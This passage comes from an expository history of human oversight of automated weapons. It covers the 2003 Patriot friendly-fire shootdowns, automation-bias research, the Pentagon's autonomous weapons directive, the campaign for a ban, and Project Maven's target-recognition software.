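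Patriot's history is stronger evidence of weakening oversight than the Vincennes case because it shows a change over time. The Army first required a person to approve each engagement, but two decades later it often relied on a person to intervene. The Army had a good reason for this change when the targets were ballistic missiles. But Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, and operators had few chances to influence what the system did next.

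### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time. It had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the battery crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an IFF query, got no answer, and fired.

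The software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were too broad. Engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not on those Iraq was likely to have. The aircraft's transponder didn't answer the battery's encrypted query, probably because it had lost power without alerting the crew. The battery couldn't send a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes.

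The battery crew could have waited, and according to the Ministry of Defence, the software would probably then have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed reckless to people who thought a missile was about to hit them, and the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. They could also have asked others what was in the sky, but their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and they reached headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

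Central Command found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had followed the rules of engagement, which is troubling because those rules allowed an attack based on a false classification and a silent transponder.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders allowed batteries to stay in automatic mode but required their launchers to be on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look.

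Ten days later, at about 11:30 p.m., an F/A-18 was returning to its aircraft carrier from central Iraq. According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each report strengthened the others' belief that the jet was a missile.

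Two matching reports are much weaker evidence when the same fault can cause both. If each battery independently mistook one aircraft in a thousand for a missile, both would mistake the same aircraft only once in a million, compared with once in a thousand if a shared cause produced every error. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars, which could well have affected more than one battery.

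According to the published summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, but in Hawley's account the tactical director there said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because the command to prepare the launchers also permitted the system to fire.

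An operator could have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so, which Hawley considered unfair hindsight. Central Command eventually decided against any discipline.

### Two errors in eleven engagements

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or casualties. The board also found that encrypted IFF performed very poorly, that air defence systems shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than it suited this war.

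In that war, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and air defences had nine ballistic missiles to engage, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The two wrongful shootdowns amounted to only one per 20,500 sorties, but they made up 18% of the eleven engagements. As in the search for tanks, real targets were so rare that even a low error rate made a large share of engagements wrongful.

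The board wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more control over major steps in an engagement. It also called for safe return corridors for aircraft and a repair to IFF. Those measures matter as much as the operator's role, because the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked evidence as well as scepticism. An operator who receives only a missile symbol and a failed IFF query has little basis for overruling the machine.

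A blanket rule to trust the automated system, or to distrust it, would have helped in one case and hurt in the other. The Vincennes crew would probably have spared the airliner if it had believed Aegis's altitude data over its own shouted reports, while the Patriot crew believed its system's classification and shot down the Tornado. On the Vincennes, the contrary evidence was on a console in the same room, so better displays and a habit of checking might have been enough. The Patriot crew needed information from outside the battery, or more time.

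### Why the Army and the Navy used automation differently

The Army and the Navy also approached automation differently, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Patriot and Aegis can both engage targets with varying amounts of human involvement. The Army relied on Patriot's automatic mode and taught crews to trust it, while the Navy put more emphasis on keeping people in control of Aegis and on their understanding of what it would do. The three researchers conclude that an organisation's training and doctrine can make its operators more or less likely to defer to a machine, even when the technology is similar.

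Hawley's account supports this for the Army. He writes that the Army trusted Patriot naively and didn't prepare crews for a job fundamentally different from controlling a weapon by hand. The comparison is weaker evidence that the Navy's approach is safer, because the services faced different threats, there were very few accidents to compare, and the deadliest one involved an Aegis ship. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. Both of the jet's crew members ejected safely.

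### Automation bias in the laboratory

Psychologists were meanwhile measuring how people behave when a computer advises them. They divided automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows the computer's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the computer didn't flag.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the classic experiment. In it, 80 students performed a simulated flight task that included watching gauges and responding to certain readings. Half had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

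The aid was mostly reliable, but it made students worse at catching the events it missed, even though the correct answer was available to them. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in roughly 65% of cases.

Students in a simple simulator aren't missile crews, but airline pilots made similar errors in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. They missed problems that the automation hadn't reported and acted on false warnings. Some later "remembered" confirming signs that had never appeared, much as the Vincennes crew remembered the airliner descending. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference.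 This suggests that naming a responsible officer won't by itself produce careful checking.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, applied the idea of automation bias to weapons in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). One of her examples was a simulation in which operators used software to help them quickly choose a suitable Tomahawk cruise missile to redirect in flight to a newly discovered target. Cummings found signs of automation bias when the software recommended a single solution, and argued that time pressure makes people less likely to look for evidence against such a recommendation. She recommended automating the tedious parts of the work but keeping the operator active in the decision. Experiments in the 2020s have tested human review of more capable software.

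Automation bias only partly explains the 2003 shootdowns. People in the experiments had reliable evidence that the computer was wrong, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none. Automation bias explains the Vincennes case even less well, because the ship's officers ignored correct computer data and believed their colleagues instead.

### Boredom and lost skill

After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect called vigilance decline, and this happens whether or not they trust a machine. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, studying why radar operators missed submarines, had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in steady jumps and report the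 occasional double jump. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour. Shorter watches reduce this decline, but they don't stop an alert operator from believing a false symbol.

Operators who rarely make decisions by hand gradually get worse at it, or never learn. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the routine work and leave people the hardest cases, which the machine can't handle, while taking away the practice that would prepare them. An operator may then notice that something is wrong with a track but not know what the problem is or how to stop the engagement.

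The inquiries don't show that boredom caused any of the three shootdowns. The Vincennes crew was overloaded, and both Patriot crews noticed their tracks promptly. Lack of skill is easier to see in the Patriot cases. The Army had given the crew that shot down the Tornado little practice with false alarms, and the tactical director apparently misjudged what an order would do in automatic mode. Switching back to semi-automatic mode would have restored the need for human approval, but crews would still have needed practice at deciding when to withhold it.

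## The campaign for a ban and the first American rule, 2007 to 2023

In November 2012, the United States became the first country to publish a policy on how much of the decision to attack it would leave to a weapon's software. Patriot and Harpy had already been in service for decades. On November 19, Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Two days later, the Pentagon issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, which did not ban these weapons.

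Academics had started the argument earlier. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, published an influential case against such weapons in 2007 and helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) two years later. *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Gubrud, 2012), published on ICRAC's website, said the directive looked like a "stony rejection" of the call for a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was launched in London in April 2013. By 2015 it had more than 50 member groups, and governments had begun to discuss the subject in Geneva (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*).

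### Directive 3000.09

The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), is an internal order on how the Pentagon develops, buys and uses weapons. It doesn't bind other agencies. Human Rights Watch noted in *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) that the directive therefore didn't cover the CIA, which ran its own drone strikes.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. A simple drone that searches for radars is therefore autonomous, while a missile that relies heavily on machine learning is semi-autonomous if an operator picked its target. The directive requires designers to let users of both kinds exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

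The Pentagon has never fixed what level of human judgment is appropriate. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of one weapon. It adds that human judgment means that people take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a chosen area for a chosen time can therefore exercise judgment without seeing any of the targets.

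Human Rights Watch asked in 2013 whether one operator supervising a dozen weapons would meet the standard, and nothing in the directive answers the question. There is a decent reason for this, since no fixed minimum would suit every use. Thirty seconds per target, for example, would be far too long for a gun that shoots down missiles and far too short for a bombing raid planned over a week. But without a minimum, the standard is nearly useless for detecting erosion of oversight, because the Pentagon can call a minute per target appropriate this year and ten seconds appropriate next year.

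### The senior review and its exemptions

The directive adds a senior review to ordinary weapons procurement. In the 2012 version, two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces fielded it. They had to check, among other things, that testers had tried the weapon under realistic conditions, that operators could readily understand it and switch it off, and that it would finish an engagement in the time its commander intended or else stop or prompt an operator for instructions.

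Many weapons don't need this review. In 2012, the Department of Defense exempted semi-autonomous weapons and those autonomous weapons, such as some jammers, that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. It also exempted supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the weapons do not select people as targets. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles in automatic mode fits this last exemption. The Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 was in automatic mode.

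The directive also does not cover cyber weapons or mines. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies governed cyber weapons. The exclusion of mines leaves out weapons like CAPTOR, which selected its own target submarine. The 2023 version also expressly excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover software that only draws up target lists for people to approve.

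A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), took the fact that no one had attempted the review as proof of how demanding it was. Developers may also have avoided it by adding a human approval step, which makes a weapon semi-autonomous. In that case, the directive kept people in the loop without requiring it. Or the Pentagon may have had little interest at the time in weapons that would need the review. The public can't tell which explanation is right. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had been reviewed, an official said he could not comment on individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch.

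### The human in the loop that nobody required

Senior American officers believed that Pentagon policy required a human in the loop. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for defences against drones, said the Army had no authority to take the human out. Two months later General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, said that a lethal attack on a person needed a human in the decision, and that he thought this was well within current policy. Allen of CSIS replied that no such requirement existed and that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. Pelini's mistake was odder than Murray's, because supervised weapons that defend against drones may not even need the senior review.

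Human Rights Watch, on the other side of the debate, had also misread the directive. In 2013 it described the directive as in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, with a basic requirement for a human in the loop and a lifespan of at most ten years. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, explains that the directive restricted neither development nor use, and that the expiry date was a routine feature of Pentagon directives. Some leaders inside the department also treated the review as a barrier to autonomy.

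For about a decade, a widespread misreading of the rules may have helped keep people in the loop. This was a weak safeguard because it depended on people not checking the text.

### What changed in 2023

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, changing several details but keeping the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Horowitz told reporters that the new version was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*.

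| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time and geographic area |
| Supervised defences exempt from review | Those on or at the crewed ships, vehicles and bases they defend | Also those located elsewhere, and those that defend uncrewed vehicles |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No test for when a change needs new approval | New review if the software, mission, surroundings or targets differ substantially |
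| What testing must do | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Waiver of the review in an urgent case | Three officials ask the deputy secretary together | Any one of four officials may ask |
| Loss of the radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets | No such clause |

In *NOTEWORTHY*, Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the old text, goes through the new one line by line. He considers the new definition of a "specific target group" the most significant clarification, because it establishes that an operator who picks a model of tank has not selected a target. The new text also adds a limit on area to the existing limit on time, so the Pentagon cannot field a weapon that searches for targets over an unlimited area or for an unlimited time.

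The rule on changes to approved weapons is sensible, because radar recognisers that did well at one viewing angle could fail at another.

The most worrying change for human oversight is in the exemption for supervised defences. Under the old rule, people were on the ship or at the base with the weapon and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. As Scharre notes, the Pentagon may now put a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vessel without the senior review. The supervisor can then stop it only while the radio link works.

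The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) omits the earlier clause on lost links, an explicit instruction to engineers. The omission is less serious than it looks, because a drone designed to hunt for targets on its own once an enemy jams it has an autonomous mode, and weapons with such a mode still require a review unless another exemption applies. The 2023 text also drops the 2012 rule that a waiver could not cover the legal review, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews of all these weapons.

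Human Rights Watch noticed that the Pentagon had also deleted several references to "control", a word American diplomats had repeatedly objected to in Geneva. An official said the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. By then, campaigners were using "control" for their own standard.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36 is a British group named after the article of Additional Protocol I on legal reviews of new weapons. It coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in response to the British government's promise that weapons would always be under human control.

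The promise of "human control" was vague. A 2011 Ministry of Defence document described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and called letting it fire by itself "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be legal if the software properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) answered that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so promising "human control" without specifying more would not rule out any weapon.

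It listed three minimum requirements. People planning or carrying out an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason the machine suggested a particular object, the aim of the mission and the likely effects. An operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Article 36 asked for this control over *individual attacks*. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* observed that others dropped those words and talked of control over weapon systems or their critical functions. The difference is large, because an operator who can switch a weapon on and off controls the system but may know nothing about the attacks it makes.

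The group's legal argument explains why it insisted on human control over each attack. Article 36 (2016) argues that the law of war binds people, not machines, and requires them to judge for each attack whether the objective is military, what harm to expect, and whether to call it off. An attack can include several shots at several objects. But if armies use autonomous weapons to stretch "an attack" from one column of tanks this morning to every tank in a province this week, one legal judgment has to cover far more events, about which the commander knows far less. Oversight would then weaken without anyone abolishing the judgment or openly breaking a rule, and measuring the seconds spent on each approval would not detect the change.

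Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 agreed, but replied that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states spelled out what they required. That is fair, but it also means the phrase can be as strict or as lenient as its user wants. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a lenient version, in which people make informed and conscious decisions, know enough to be sure the attack is lawful, and have a tested weapon and proper training. They count a fighter pilot who has seconds to fire at a blip beyond visual range as having meaningful control. ICRAC wanted a commander with full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Scharre, in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, objected that a strict reading would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult, which is a sound objection because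 nobody can call back an artillery shell.

### Harpy under the two standards

Israel's radar-hunting Harpy drone illustrates how the American standard and Article 36's differ. It can stay over an area for up to nine hours. Suppose a commander sends one to search a circle with a radius of 50 kilometres, or about 7,850 square kilometres. Five hours later, an enemy crew parks a mobile radar beside an apartment block and turns it on, and the Harpy dives at the radar.

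Under the directive, Harpy is an autonomous weapon, and an American equivalent would need the senior review, which it could pass. The commander chose the region, the hours and the kinds of radar, knew how the weapon worked, and considered beforehand who lived in the area. The reviewers could find this an appropriate level of human judgment, because the directive requires judgment about using the weapon but does not require a person to approve each target.

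The same flight fails Article 36's standard. Someone launched the drone by a positive action, and someone can be held accountable for it. But no one had any information about this radar or the apartment block at the time of the attack, and Article 36 holds that a machine may not set its own military objective unless a person authorises it on the basis of a legal judgment.

A different Harpy flight might satisfy both standards. If scouts are watching a radar in open country and the commander limits Harpy to within one kilometre of it for ten minutes, the commander knows roughly what Harpy will hit and what is nearby. Article 36 accepts that control weakens as the area and time grow, but doesn't specify the area or duration at which it stops being meaningful. In this example, the two standards differ more over how Harpy is used than over Harpy itself, which is a problem for anyone who wants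 to ban a category of machine.

### What campaigners wanted to ban

The campaign wanted to ban only some of the weapons that fire by themselves. Human Rights Watch excluded "automatic" defences such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, because they follow a pre-programmed sequence against incoming munitions in a structured environment. It included weapons with a human on the loop if that person's supervision is too limited to matter.

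Scharre objects to drawing the line at complexity because simple automation can be dangerous too. The example is Patriot, which most people would call automated rather than autonomous. It killed three airmen in 2003, partly because people did not fully understand how it worked. A ban that exempts automatic defences would not have covered some of the best-documented failures of supervised weapons.

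For the weapons it did cover, the campaign had four main arguments. Better target recognition would answer some of them much more than others.

### Civilians and proportionality

*Losing Humanity* based its argument on the legal duties of distinction and proportionality. Many modern fighters wear no uniform, so telling them from civilians requires judging people's intentions. The report argued that machines can't do this and can't weigh civilian lives against military advantage. If both claims are true, fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the law.

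Its best-known example is a mother who runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A human soldier could recognise her fear, but a robot might register one person charging and two armed people.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, replied that the proper comparison was with real soldiers, who get frightened, angry and tired. He argued that a robot has no life to protect and could hold fire until the target was confirmed. Arkin cited a 2006 Army survey in which about a tenth of American soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians, and proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any shot that broke a coded set of legal constraints. He also cited the Vincennes, arguing that a machine would not distort data to fit its expectations. That case supports him, since Aegis had the airliner's altitude right, but the Tornado case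 is equally good evidence against him, because there the machine supplied the false classification. Arkin presented this as a research aim and supported a moratorium until the technology had met the standard.

Michael Schmitt, a law professor and former Air Force lawyer, made a narrower reply in 2013, arguing that a weapon that can't recognise civilians is still lawful to use where there are none, such as in a tank battle in empty desert or against submarines at sea. On proportionality, he noted that armed forces already used a systematic method to estimate civilian harm. He argued that a machine could run the estimate, and commanders could set in advance how much harm a given type of target would justify.

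Schmitt's first point shows that the argument doesn't justify a total ban, though it could still justify keeping such weapons out of towns. The second point is weaker because a target's military value can change quickly. A tank of great military value at dawn may be out of fuel and surrounded by noon, but a limit set at dawn would still allow the weapon to kill the same number of people to destroy it.

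This argument depends on accuracy more than any of the others. Human Rights Watch had good reason to doubt the recognisers of its day, given how often the radar classifier of the 1990s had mislabelled a Humvee. But claims about what software can't do often stop being true as software improves. Better recognition could in principle answer the objection about distinction, including the toy guns. It would only partly answer the one about proportionality, because it could help count the people in a farmhouse but not decide whether destroying a tank justifies killing them.

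Article 36's version of the argument doesn't depend on accuracy. If the law requires a person to judge each attack, replacing that person with a machine breaks the law, however accurate the machine is. The usual reply is that a person did judge the attack when launching the weapon, so the dispute returns to how long a period and how large an area one judgment can cover.

### Responsibility

Sparrow's 2007 article, *Killer Robots*, starts from the principle in just war theory that it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in a war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that learns from experience and then commits what would be a war crime, and considers three candidates for the blame.

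The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, and they could not predict what it would learn. The commander ordered its use but did not control which targets it chose, so Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the commander for its choice. Nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Since none of them can fairly be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that using the weapon would be wrong. Later writers called this problem the responsibility gap, or the accountability gap.

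The lawyers answer that commanders are already responsible. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine fits machines badly because a machine can't commit a crime. A better fit is the more direct rule that a commander who knowingly sends a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers into a crowded town is personally guilty of an offence. That rule covers recklessness, but not a careful commander whose well-tested weapon does something nobody foresaw.

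The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller addressed that harder case in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They compare weapons to other engineered things, which all have a tolerated rate of failure. If engineers build a bridge to survive any flood likely to occur in a thousand years and a worse flood destroys it, there may be no one to blame, but the engineers are to blame if it fell because they used cheap steel. In the same way, they argue, the people who set a weapon's permitted error rate must justify it, and the maker is at fault if the weapon exceeds it. Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths within the limit will be nobody's fault, provided that the weapon distributes the risks of war fairly and does not shift them onto civilians.

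Their reply is more convincing, partly because the responsibility gap already exists. People were operating the battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003, and Central Command still found no negligence. Sparrow's argument also doesn't apply to weapons like Harpy, which don't learn and behave as their makers describe, so a commander who uses one can fairly be held responsible for the result.

Better recognition would mean fewer deaths for which no one can be blamed, but it would not close the responsibility gap. It might even widen the gap if the improvement came from software whose errors are harder to foresee. For Simpson and Müller, though, accuracy matters a great deal, because a permitted error rate is defensible only if it is low.

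### Dignity

Christof Heyns, the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, asked states in 2013 to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots. He thought it might be wrong to let a robot decide whom to kill, even if it followed the law. The philosopher Peter Asaro had made a similar argument in 2012. He argued that killing is justified only if the person doing it considers the reasons for it and is able to decide against it. In his view, a machine can't consider anything and only matches a pattern, so it treats its victim as an object. At the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, said that giving a machine this power "crosses a fundamental moral line", according to IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines*.

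The standard objection is that people have long died this way in war. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, and an artillery crew fires at a map reference 20 kilometres away without knowing who is there. If those deaths don't violate dignity in some special way, it is hard to see why death by a more discriminating weapon would.

Mines are a poor example for critics of the dignity argument, since more than 160 states have banned the anti-personnel kind. But states banned them mainly because they go on maiming civilians for decades, not because they kill without human judgment. Artillery is a stronger example. A defender of the dignity argument can say that the gunners' commander at least decided to hit this place at this hour, whereas nobody makes such a decision when a weapon searches a district for people all day. That difference is real, but it disappears if the weapon searches one field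 for ten minutes.

The dignity argument also counts against some strikes that a human approves, which its supporters may not want. An operator who clicks "approve" two seconds after a name appears on a screen has not considered the reasons for ending that life either. If dignity requires such consideration, having a human in the loop is enough only when that person is really thinking about the target. The argument concerns weapons aimed at people, so it applies much less to weapons that hunt radars or empty vehicles. By 2023 Human Rights Watch was asking for a separate prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people.

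The dignity argument would still apply to a recogniser that never made a mistake, which makes it the most durable argument for a ban. It is also the one that could mean accepting the most deaths. Suppose that in similar operations human-approved attacks killed ten civilians and autonomous ones killed four. Anyone who rejected autonomous attacks on grounds of dignity would have to accept six more deaths. People who think mainly about the number of victims will find that intolerable, and testing weapons cannot settle their disagreement with people who think some ways of killing are wrong whatever the numbers.

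### Spread, and the threshold for war

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by thousands of people, in which AI and robotics researchers asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They worried mostly that these weapons would soon be cheap to make because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials. They expected that if one major power built them, others would follow, and the weapons would reach black markets, terrorists and dictators. They granted that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce the owner's casualties, but warned that this would make it easier to go to war.

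Two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, had already argued in 2013 that a ban would not work. They said autonomy arrives in small, useful and apparently harmless steps, with no obvious place to draw the line. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs human permission to fire may differ only in its software from one that doesn't. States that obey the law would give up the weapons while others cheated. To the objection that autonomous weapons would make it easier to go to war, they replied that the same could be said of anything that protects soldiers, including body armour. They preferred to let states develop common standards gradually under the existing law of war.

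The military record up to then gave some support to both sides. Scharre asked in 2014 why armed forces had built so few weapons like Harpy when the technology was decades old. The US Navy had fielded a missile in the 1980s that searched for Soviet ships beyond the horizon, but retired it in the 1990s, reportedly because officers had no good way of knowing where to fire it. The developers of a later American design, a small missile that loitered over a wide area, added a human in the loop, as did the makers of Harpy's successor, the Harop. Commanders like a radio link because it lets them change their minds and avoid wasting expensive weapons. This counts against an unstoppable race towards autonomy. But the restraint depended on the link, and Scharre expected jamming to force states to choose whether a weapon that lost its link would abandon its attack or continue without human control.

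Article 36 argued that a treaty would help even if some states stayed out, because it would stigmatize the weapons. The landmine treaty is the obvious precedent, since production and trade fell sharply even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia. The stigma had lasted nearly three decades, but it was not enough to keep the countries that felt most in danger in the treaty. Their withdrawal makes Anderson and Waxman's prediction look stronger, although a ban that holds for decades in most of the world is still worth something.

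Better target recognition strengthens the campaigners' argument about who will own these weapons, even though it would reassure someone worried about mistakes. A cheap drone is of little use to a warlord unless it can find its target, and it becomes a serious weapon once it can do so reliably.

By early 2023, more than 70 countries considered a new treaty with prohibitions and restrictions necessary, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States preferred voluntary commitments, and any decision at the talks in Geneva required consensus.

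## Learned recognition and Project Maven, 2012 to 2025

In the autumn of 2012, a few weeks before the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, a neural network won the leading international contest for photo-labelling software by a wide margin. Engineers had chosen which features earlier target recognisers measured and which templates they compared, whereas a neural network learns its features from labelled examples. Target recognition researchers soon adopted neural networks, and in 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to use them on video from its drones.

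Neural networks made recognisers easier to extend to new targets but harder to inspect. With a template-based recogniser, an analyst could compare a T-72 template with a radar image and see that the fuel drums had caused the mismatch. A neural network stores what it has learned in a huge set of numbers, no single one of which corresponds to a fuel drum. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* that this opacity hinders the practical use of radar recognisers, even though neural networks have made them much more accurate.

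### From imagery to a working recogniser

Developers first need imagery of each target from many angles and in varied weather and terrain, along with imagery of whatever the software might mistake for it. Armed forces tend to have a lot of one kind of imagery and very little of the rest. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, reports that Maven's first models trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are much scarcer. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a December 2021 Defense One article, reports that developers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images generated from real ones. These images can vary the angle and light, but they leave out anything their makers didn't think of.

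People then label the imagery by drawing a box around each object and naming it from a list. The recogniser can report only the kinds of object on that list. If the list has no entry for a school bus, it will report a school bus as a truck or not at all. It also learns the labellers' mistakes, so if they often mark men with shovels as armed, the recogniser will do the same.

Developers set part of the labelled imagery aside for testing. Video is easy to split badly because each frame is almost identical to the one before. If neighbouring frames end up in both the training set and the test set, the network can score well by memorising the scene. Holding back entire flights or locations gives a lower score that better predicts how the network will perform on the next mission.

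A network's numbers, called weights, are random when training begins. The network passes small filters over an image, then further filters over the results, until it produces a score for each type of object. The training software measures the error between those scores and the correct label, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect that error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. After enough repetitions, the early filters usually respond to edges and bright spots, and later ones to combinations such as a gun barrel on a turret. Because the label doesn't specify which part of the image to use, the network will use anything in the picture that goes with the label, including the ground around a tank.

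Somebody then has to set the threshold. The recogniser in the earlier example, which examined 10,000 objects including 50 targets, made 45 correct reports and 199 false ones. Raising its threshold might leave 30 correct reports and 20 false ones. The operator would have 50 reports to check instead of 244, and 60% of them would be right instead of 18%, but the recogniser would miss 20 targets instead of five. Which setting is better depends on whether the army is more worried about missing a missile launcher or hitting a tractor. Whoever sets the threshold makes that choice for the operators, who may never learn which setting was chosen.

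Testing should reproduce the conditions of use. A National Academies committee that studied AI testing in the US Air Force pointed out that users will compare the software with how well the job was done before they had it. That comparison is fair if somebody measured how well people did the job. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a separate company, MORSE, tested Maven's software continuously as developers changed it.

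Some problems appear only on the operator's screen. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first models analyzed each frame of video separately. They often detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next, so the markings flickered and distracted operators. The team also had to choose whether to mark people with a box or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on a person's shoulder. A common fix for flicker is to show a box only if the software has detected the object in several recent frames. This gives operators a steadier picture but removes a visible sign that the detection is uncertain.

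Developers retrain the network as conditions change. Soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tried out Maven in a series of exercises, noticed that one algorithm did worse when the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The software had a 90-day cycle of development, testing and release, which proved too slow after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), Manson says that the models weren't adapted to snow or to tanks, and that companies retrained them overnight.

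Fast retraining is probably the best remedy for changed conditions, but it makes every published accuracy figure out of date, and operators who have learned where the old version fails must learn where the new one does. If developers train the next version on labels that operators approved, retraining can also reinforce the network's mistakes that operators carelessly approved.

### Why 90% confidence can mean 25% accuracy

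Recognisers usually attach a confidence score to each report, but training doesn't guarantee that the scores are "calibrated". Calibrated scores match how often the software is right, so that nine in ten reports with a score of 90% are correct.

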